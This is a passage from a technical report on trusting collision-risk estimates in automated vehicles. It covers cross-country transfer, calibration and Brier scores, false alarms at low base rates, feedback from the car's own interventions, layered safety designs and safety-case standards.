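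Other tests of transfer show larger losses. Hicsonmez and colleagues trained their accident-anticipation network on CAP, the large collection of accident videos, and tested it on Nexar's dashcam clips. Its average recall with at most 10% false alarms was 36%, compared with 51% after training on Nexar clips. They suggest that differences in geography, cameras and traffic caused the drop. On DADA, however, the CAP-trained network did slightly better than one trained on DADA (46% against 44%), probably because CAP has five times as many training videos.

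*Ozone* (2026) reports an area under the curve of 0.86 for crash risk in a familiar city and 0.79 in an unfamiliar one, and calls this a transfer efficiency of 92%. If this is the ROC curve, guessing would score 0.5, so the model kept only 81% of its advantage over guessing (0.29 ÷ 0.36).

Local training can also make a model worse. *PhaseShift* (2026) took networks that had learned to predict road users' paths from about 400,000 examples and adapted them to five new intersections, using 1,000 local examples each. At one site, adaptation raised the error of predictions 10 s ahead by 28% compared with leaving the network alone. The adapted networks still had a lower average error at 10 s at every site than networks trained on 100,000 local examples, but at 2 s they did worse at three of the five. *PhaseShift* did not train a network on the 1,000 local examples alone, so the results don't show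 how much of the benefit came from the earlier training. Engineers need separate local data to check whether adaptation has improved predictions as far ahead as they need them.

Differences between countries seem to matter most for early predictions. *Predicting Pedestrian Crossing Behavior in Germany and Japan* (Zhang, Sprenger and colleagues, 2024) used data from 60 people in each country who crossed a virtual street. When a random forest predicted the paths of people in Japan from what had happened before they stepped into the road, its average error was 0.85 m after training on Japanese data and 1.01 m after training on German data. When it also had the positions and speeds of nearby cars when they stepped out, the errors were almost the same, at 0.465 and 0.468 m.

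A neural network that predicted whether people would use a zebra crossing lost two to three percentage points of accuracy when it was trained on data from one country and applied in the other. Training on data from both countries gave the best average accuracy, 95.2%, compared with 94.1% for separate national models. GSSM's training data also mixed countries and road types.

Adapting a model still requires experts. *A Concept for Efficient Scalability of Automated Driving* (2025) proposes that experts in each country rate possible manoeuvres, and that developers use the ratings to adjust the driving software. How many ratings a country would need is still unknown.

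### Where each side is strongest

The best argument for experts is that some dangerous events are missing from the data. If a fleet completes 1,000 drives without a lorry losing its load, the true rate could still be as high as one in 330 drives. An expert can add this event and its likely causes and effects to a network before anyone has recorded it. *Simulating the Unseen* warns that models fitted only to past crashes may have too few examples, or may learn the oddities of the few they have. It recommends adding near misses and simulations, but someone still has to decide what the simulator should include.

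Schneider and colleagues argue for expert systems for a related reason: formulas such as TTC leave out what people know about how road users interact. They concede that nobody has worked out how to identify all the relevant risk factors, so relying on experts doesn't guarantee a complete model.

The best argument for data is that sensible experts can be wrong about common events. Zhang and colleagues found that pedestrians who waited longer accepted larger gaps in traffic in both countries, though an expert might well assume that waiting makes pedestrians impatient and willing to accept smaller ones. In Germany, the average accepted gap rose from 5.9 s after a 5 s wait to 6.2 s after a 25 s wait. They attribute this to cautious people being more willing to wait. Waiting may still make any one person less patient, and people did accept smaller gaps after letting more gaps go by. But a network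 that treated a long wait as a sign of a risky crossing would misjudge the people who wait that long.

These strengths suggest that experts should draw the arrows and fill in the rows for rare situations, with data used to revise the rows for common ones. This works for a Bayesian network, whose rows can be changed one at a time, but not for a neural network that learns from images, where experts can contribute mainly by choosing the training examples and labels.

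Data can reveal a cause that the experts forgot. If pedestrians near bus stops step into the road three times as often as the network predicts, the network probably needs a variable for bus stops. Engineers will notice this pattern only if someone has recorded where the bus stops are.

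## When can a risk estimate be trusted in a moving car?

A risk estimate can be good in three different ways. It can rank dangerous situations above safe ones, give correct probabilities, and come early enough to help. A model can have one of these qualities and lack another:

- A model that gives every dangerous situation a risk of 0.9 and every harmless one 0.8 ranks them perfectly, but its probabilities are far too high.
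- A model that always gives the average collision rate has correct probabilities, but it can't tell one situation from another.
- A model that recognises every collision 0.1 s ahead ranks them perfectly but is of little use. Braking at 8 m/s² for that long slows the car by only 3 km/h.

Li and colleagues measured the ranking and warning time of their comparison-based risk score, but not its calibration. Those measurements are enough for a warning system, but a planner that keeps the collision probability below a limit needs the probability itself to be accurate.

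### Checking the probabilities

*Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (2026) describes a model as well calibrated if about 80% of the cases to which it gives a probability of 80% turn out as predicted. A reliability diagram shows how well calibrated a model is. To draw one, engineers group the estimates by size and plot each group's average estimate against the share of cases in which the event happened. For a calibrated model, the points lie on the diagonal.

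The Brier score condenses the comparison into one number. It is the average of (probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, so lower is better. Suppose 10 of 100 recorded situations ended in a collision, 8 of them among the 20 that look riskiest (all numbers invented):

| Model | Estimate for the riskiest 20 | Estimate for the other 80 | Average calibration error | Brier score |
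|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.090 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.025 | 0 | 0.068 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.100 |

Model C ranks the situations exactly as B does, but all its estimates are twice as high as they should be. Its Brier score is therefore worse than that of A, which doesn't rank them at all. The Murphy decomposition, which *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026) applies to probabilities drawn from police crash reports, separates the two effects:

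Brier score = calibration error − separation + uncertainty

The calibration error is the average squared gap in the reliability diagram. Separation measures how much the collision rate differs between groups, and uncertainty depends only on the overall rate. For C, calibration error minus separation plus uncertainty is 0.0325 − 0.0225 + 0.09 = 0.10. For B, the calibration error is zero.

Engineers can often repair poor calibration without retraining the model. In the example, multiplying C's log odds by 0.75 and subtracting 1.45 turns its estimates into B's. A simpler method, temperature scaling, divides all log odds by one number. Neither method changes the ranking of the estimates. In *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026), temperature scaling lowered a collision predictor's Brier score from 0.093 to 0.079 on 1,000 test examples.

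### Why small probabilities are hard to check

When collisions are rare, a low Brier score is little evidence that a model estimates risk well. A model that always gives a risk of zero has a score equal to the share of cases that end in a collision, which could be one in a million.

*Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* describes a simulation of a small robot moving through a crowd. When the software was overconfident about the robot's position and the pedestrians' movements, it estimated an average collision risk of 0.09% in the densest crowd, but the robot was in collision 4.8% of the time. The Brier score was 0.047, hardly better than the 0.048 from always predicting zero risk.

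Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome. It showed the error much more clearly because it heavily penalises near-zero estimates for events that occur. It was 1.04, compared with 0.13 when the software assumed larger errors in its pedestrian predictions. The paper calls the estimates in the second case overly conservative, but at 1.6% they were well below the actual 4.1%. When the software also assumed large errors in the robot's own position, probability dilution halved the estimated risk. The robot then sped up, and the share of successful runs fell from 95% to 67%.

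Small probabilities should be compared by ratio. An estimate of 1 in 1,000 when the true risk is 1 in 10,000 is off by only 0.0009, but it is ten times too high. *Beyond the Cube* (2026), which studies collisions between pieces of space debris, therefore uses logarithmic scales. It also counts how many real collisions had an estimated risk of exactly zero.

Coarse outputs can also make a model overestimate risk. Suppose a model estimates the risk as zero in 90% of situations and at least 1% in the rest. Its average estimate is then at least 0.1%. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, that average is at least ten times too high, so the model is not calibrated, even if it ranks situations correctly by risk.

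The main obstacle to trusting a risk estimate is the amount of data needed to check it. Measuring a collision rate to within about 20% takes roughly 100 collisions. If the risk is 1 in 100,000 per situation, it takes about 10 million situations to observe that many. A reliability diagram, which groups situations by predicted risk and compares each group's prediction with its observed collision rate, needs roughly 100 crashes in every group. Drivers in the SHRP2 study covered about 2.3 million miles for every 100 crashes.

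Simulators can supply more collisions, but their designers choose how often collisions happen. *MotoSafety* (2026), for example, reports that predicted and observed collision rates matched closely for motorcyclists in a simulator. If half of all simulated situations end in a collision but only 1 in 10,000 real ones do, an estimate of 0.5 that is correct in the simulator should be 0.0001 on the road, even if the simulator is realistic in every other way.

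Engineers can check the parts of an estimate that concern common events. For example, they can test whether a predicted 80% chance of a lane change is right with a few hours of traffic, because lane changes are so frequent. But the chance that a lane change leads to a collision is still hard to measure.

### False alarms when danger is rare

Suppose a model has a recall of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, meaning that it raises an alarm in 1% of safe time windows. How many of its alarms are justified depends on how common danger is. The table shows the results for a million windows:

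| Share of critical windows | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475,000 | 5,000 | 99% |
| 8% | 76,000 | 9,200 | 89% |
| 1% | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

The model is the same in every row. It looks almost perfect on a test set in which half the windows are critical, but if 1 in 10,000 is critical, over 99% of its alarms are false. With one-second windows, the driver would get 36 false alarms an hour and a correct one about every three hours. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500 non-critical windows.

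Xiong and colleagues trained a small network to monitor a driving planner, and their results show the same effect. On recordings of real traffic, 8% of the planner's paths came too close to another road user. With the threshold set to catch half of these, 63% of the alarms were correct. In a simulator where half the paths were dangerous, the figure was 95%. The larger share of dangerous paths explains the increase, because the monitor's false-alarm rate on the real recordings, which works out at 2.6%, would also make 95% of the alarms correct in the simulator. If 1 path in 10,000 were dangerous, the same rate would make only 0.2% of the alarms correct.

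Counting windows can also mislead because one hazard usually sets off several alarms in a row, so Xiong and colleagues grouped consecutive alarms into events. The monitor detected 34% to 54% of the dangerous episodes, depending on the planner, when they allowed one false event every two minutes, and 71% to 84% when they allowed one every 30 seconds. The test used only 50 minutes of driving, which is too little to measure a rate such as one false alarm an hour.

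Low precision can be acceptable if the car's response is mild. Suppose needless emergency braking does a fiftieth of the harm of the collision it might prevent. Braking is then worthwhile only if the collision risk is above about 2%, so alarms that are right 0.9% of the time don't justify it. If easing off the accelerator could prevent the same collision and did a thousandth of the collision's harm, the threshold would be 0.1%, and the same alarms would be good enough.

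### What happens once the car acts on the estimate?

A car that acts on its risk estimate changes the data that engineers later use to check it. Suppose a calibrated model gives a risk of 20% to 1,000 situations. If the car did nothing, 200 of them would end in a collision. The car brakes every time, and only 10 end in a collision. The recordings now show a collision rate of 1%, and the 190 prevented collisions look like false alarms. If engineers retrain the model on these recordings, it will estimate the risk of such situations at about 1%. The car may then stop braking in them, which would bring the collisions back.

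A false alarm can also be counted as correct. Many projects label a situation as dangerous if somebody braked hard, and that rule applies even when the false alarm caused the braking.

One remedy is to run the model while a person drives, without letting it control the car. This removes the car's own reactions from the data but not the driver's. Another is to evaluate the planned path instead of the one the car took. Xiong and colleagues checked whether each planned path would have come within a metre of where other road users actually went. However, those road users were reacting to what the ego vehicle did, and might have given way if it had followed the plan.

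Engineers can also replay an alarm in a simulator with the braking removed, but the result depends on how accurately the simulator reproduces other drivers' behavior. They could withhold mild responses at random in a small share of cases and compare the outcomes, although doing this when the system predicts a serious crash would be indefensible.

### Three ways to limit the harm of a wrong estimate

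Since nobody can fully verify these estimates, the design of the car should limit what a wrong one can do.

| Design | Estimate too low | Estimate too high |
|---|---|---|
| The estimate can only add caution | The car drives as it would without the estimate | The car slows or brakes needlessly |
| The estimate can relax a rule | The car keeps too small a margin | The car keeps the full margin |
| A fixed rule can override the estimate | The rule limits the danger, if its own inputs are right | The needless caution remains |

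The monitor by Xiong and colleagues follows the first design because it can only make the car brake. In simulated emergencies, it cut the share of runs that ended in a collision from 36.6% to 0.6% for stationary obstacles and from 70.0% to 14.8% for vehicles from the side, but only from 85.2% to 55.6% for oncoming vehicles. All the runs were dangerous and the car never released the brake, so the test couldn't measure the harm of unnecessary stops, such as being hit from behind.

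A monitor that only adds caution can still fail when the planner does. Between 11% and 21% of the dangerous paths in the real recordings involved an object the planner hadn't detected, and a version of the monitor that relied only on the planner's internal signals caught fewer of these paths than of the other dangerous ones.

It is riskier to let the estimate adjust the parameters of RSS, as Schneider and colleagues propose. In the earlier example, two cars at 20 m/s that can both brake at 8 m/s² need a gap of 26.25 m. If the model classifies the traffic as calm and lowers the front car's assumed maximum braking to 6 m/s², the required gap shrinks to 17.9 m. If the front car then brakes at 8 m/s², an ego vehicle following at that distance hits it at a closing speed of 36 km/h.

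Approving the possible settings in advance would reduce this danger. Schneider and colleagues describe conditional safety certificates, which list the guarantees a system can give and the conditions for each. Safety experts check the list during development, and the vehicle uses simple Boolean logic to work out which guarantees currently hold. A car using this method for following distances could choose between approved gaps but could not set a shorter one.

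Schneider and colleagues keep a simple layer as the last defence. Safety has to depend on this layer, even if it hardly ever acts, because they see no way to get strong evidence that a learned component will always work as intended.

The last layer must use a smaller margin than the adjustable rule. If it enforced the full 26.25 m, the car could never use a relaxed setting. An emergency brake that acts only when the required deceleration becomes high would leave room for adjustment. It would also need its own sensor, since a fixed rule that relies on the same camera will miss any pedestrian the camera fails to detect.

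### A learned margin with a physical limit

Luo, Jiang and colleagues (October 2026), in *Which Trajectory Is Safer?*, combined a formula with learning in a different way. Their measure, FutureRisk, ranks paths that a vehicle has already driven, including those that ended without a collision:

1. A formula gives the safety time the vehicle needs, which is the reaction time plus closing speed ÷ available deceleration, plus an allowance for uncertainty. With 1 s, 5 m/s, 5 m/s² and 0.5 s (invented values), the result is 2.5 s.
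2. A neural network adapts this time to the situation, but its median must stay between half and twice the formula's value, here 1.25 to 5 s.
3. Another part of the network estimates when a critical event occurs, meaning a collision or an unusually sharp evasive manoeuvre. The risk is roughly the probability that this event comes sooner than the required safety time.
4. A final learned correction can change the log odds by at most 2, so a risk of 0.5 can become anything from 0.12 to 0.88.

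The software then combines the risks from all nearby road users into one score. Luo and colleagues tested it on 1,656 four-second recordings from DeepAccident, a simulated data set:

| Measure | Area under the ROC curve | Area under the precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|
| FutureRisk | 0.793 | 0.490 |
| Two-dimensional TTC | 0.685 | 0.425 |
| Learned measure with no physical formula | 0.662 | 0.452 |
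| GSSM | 0.567 | 0.226 |
| RSS | 0.529 | 0.199 |

About 20% of the recordings in the full data set contain a collision, so guessing would score about 0.20 in the last column. RSS did no better, but it is meant to identify gaps that would be unsafe in the worst case, not to predict which of them lead to a crash. GSSM was trained on real traffic data and got no extra training for this test.

FutureRisk also had more information than RSS and GSSM. It uses the recorded movements over the whole four seconds, while RSS and GSSM assess each moment from the present state. FutureRisk therefore can't run in a moving car, and Luo and colleagues leave live risk estimation for future work.

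Other results are less impressive. When the researchers shifted the ego vehicle's path sideways in small steps, from a collision to a clearance of 6 m, the score changed smoothly, but by no more than 0.19 in total. In a comparison of four planners, one planner's near miss scored higher (0.975) than another's collision in the same scenario (0.962). Because there were at most 15 clips for each planner, this near miss was enough to reverse the order of the two.

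Luo and colleagues overstate the role of physics when they conclude that about 70% of each score comes from the physical formula. They count only the final correction as learned, although a network also adjusts the safety time and estimates when the critical event happens. The hard limit, which keeps the score between half and twice the formula's value, is a better safeguard than the percentage because a reviewer can check what the car would do at both ends of the range.

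### What a safety case has to show

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. ISO 26262, the standard for electronic systems, deals with faults, but a risk model can also be dangerous when nothing is broken, for example if it doesn't account for low sun hiding pedestrians.

ISO 21448 covers such cases under the name "safety of the intended functionality". Developers look for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, show that the remaining risk in known scenarios is acceptable, and argue that few dangerous scenarios remain undiscovered. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance for AI in road vehicles, including guidance on safety requirements for the model, data selection, and monitoring in use.

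The United Nations' vehicle-regulation forum adopted rules for automated driving systems on 24 June 2026, and they take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). Manufacturers must have their safety management audited, test their systems rigorously, monitor them continuously and record data, so that the vehicles pose no unreasonable risk. *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (2026) adds that manufacturers must document product safety and keep vehicles safe after they enter service. China, which helped write the rules, is preparing mandatory national standards with more detailed requirements, Xinhua reported in *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026).

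These duties apply to the whole driving system, and the risk model is one part of it. For a learned risk model, a convincing safety case would have to show at least the following:

- **Consequences of errors.** It states what the car does with the estimate, and what happens if the estimate is too low or too high.
- **Coverage.** The data represent the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is designed to operate, including rare combinations such as heavy rain at night.
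- **Missed dangers.** If a model recognised all 1,541 SHRP2 crashes, its true recall would probably be at least 99.8%, provided that those crashes are independent and represent the ones it will meet.
- **False alarms.** Developers have measured them in continuous driving. Three hours without one show only that the rate is probably below one an hour.
- **Calibration.** The probabilities are right wherever the car uses them as probabilities, and not just as a ranking.
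- **Shared failures.** The fallback layer doesn't depend on the sensor or software whose failure it is supposed to cover.
- **Changes after release.** Monitoring accounts for the car's own interventions, and developers repeat the tests after each update.

### Is a readable model easier to assure?

Readable models let a reviewer find mistakes, such as the reversed distance limits behind LADRI's labels, without waiting for a test to expose them. They also allow proofs like the one for RSS. Iberraken and Adouane think AI struggles to guarantee functional safety, mainly because learned systems lack the transparency of models based on equations.

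People can read a model and still overlook what it leaves out. The RSS formula is short and public, yet it gives too small a gap for a car that can brake harder than the lorry in front. Size also makes a model hard to check, since nobody can review a probability table with 300,000 rows line by line.

Requiring a readable model could also mean more crashes. Xiong and colleagues compared their opaque monitor with a simple check for overlap between the planned path and the predicted paths of others. In simulated emergencies, the collision rate was 33.3% when the simple check triggered braking and 23.7% when the opaque monitor did. But opaque models aren't always more accurate. Luo and colleagues found that two-dimensional TTC had a larger area under the ROC curve than either GSSM or the learned measure with no physical formula.

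The evidence needed to trust a risk estimate depends on how rare failures must be. If a model handles about 3,000 varied critical events without a miss, it probably misses fewer than 1 in 1,000, whether or not anyone can understand how it works. Showing a rate below one in a million would take 3 million such events, more than any developer can collect. The safety argument then has to rely on the model's design, which a reviewer can check only by understanding it. This favours a readable rule for the last layer of defence. Accuracy in tests matters more for a model that only makes the car slow down earlier.
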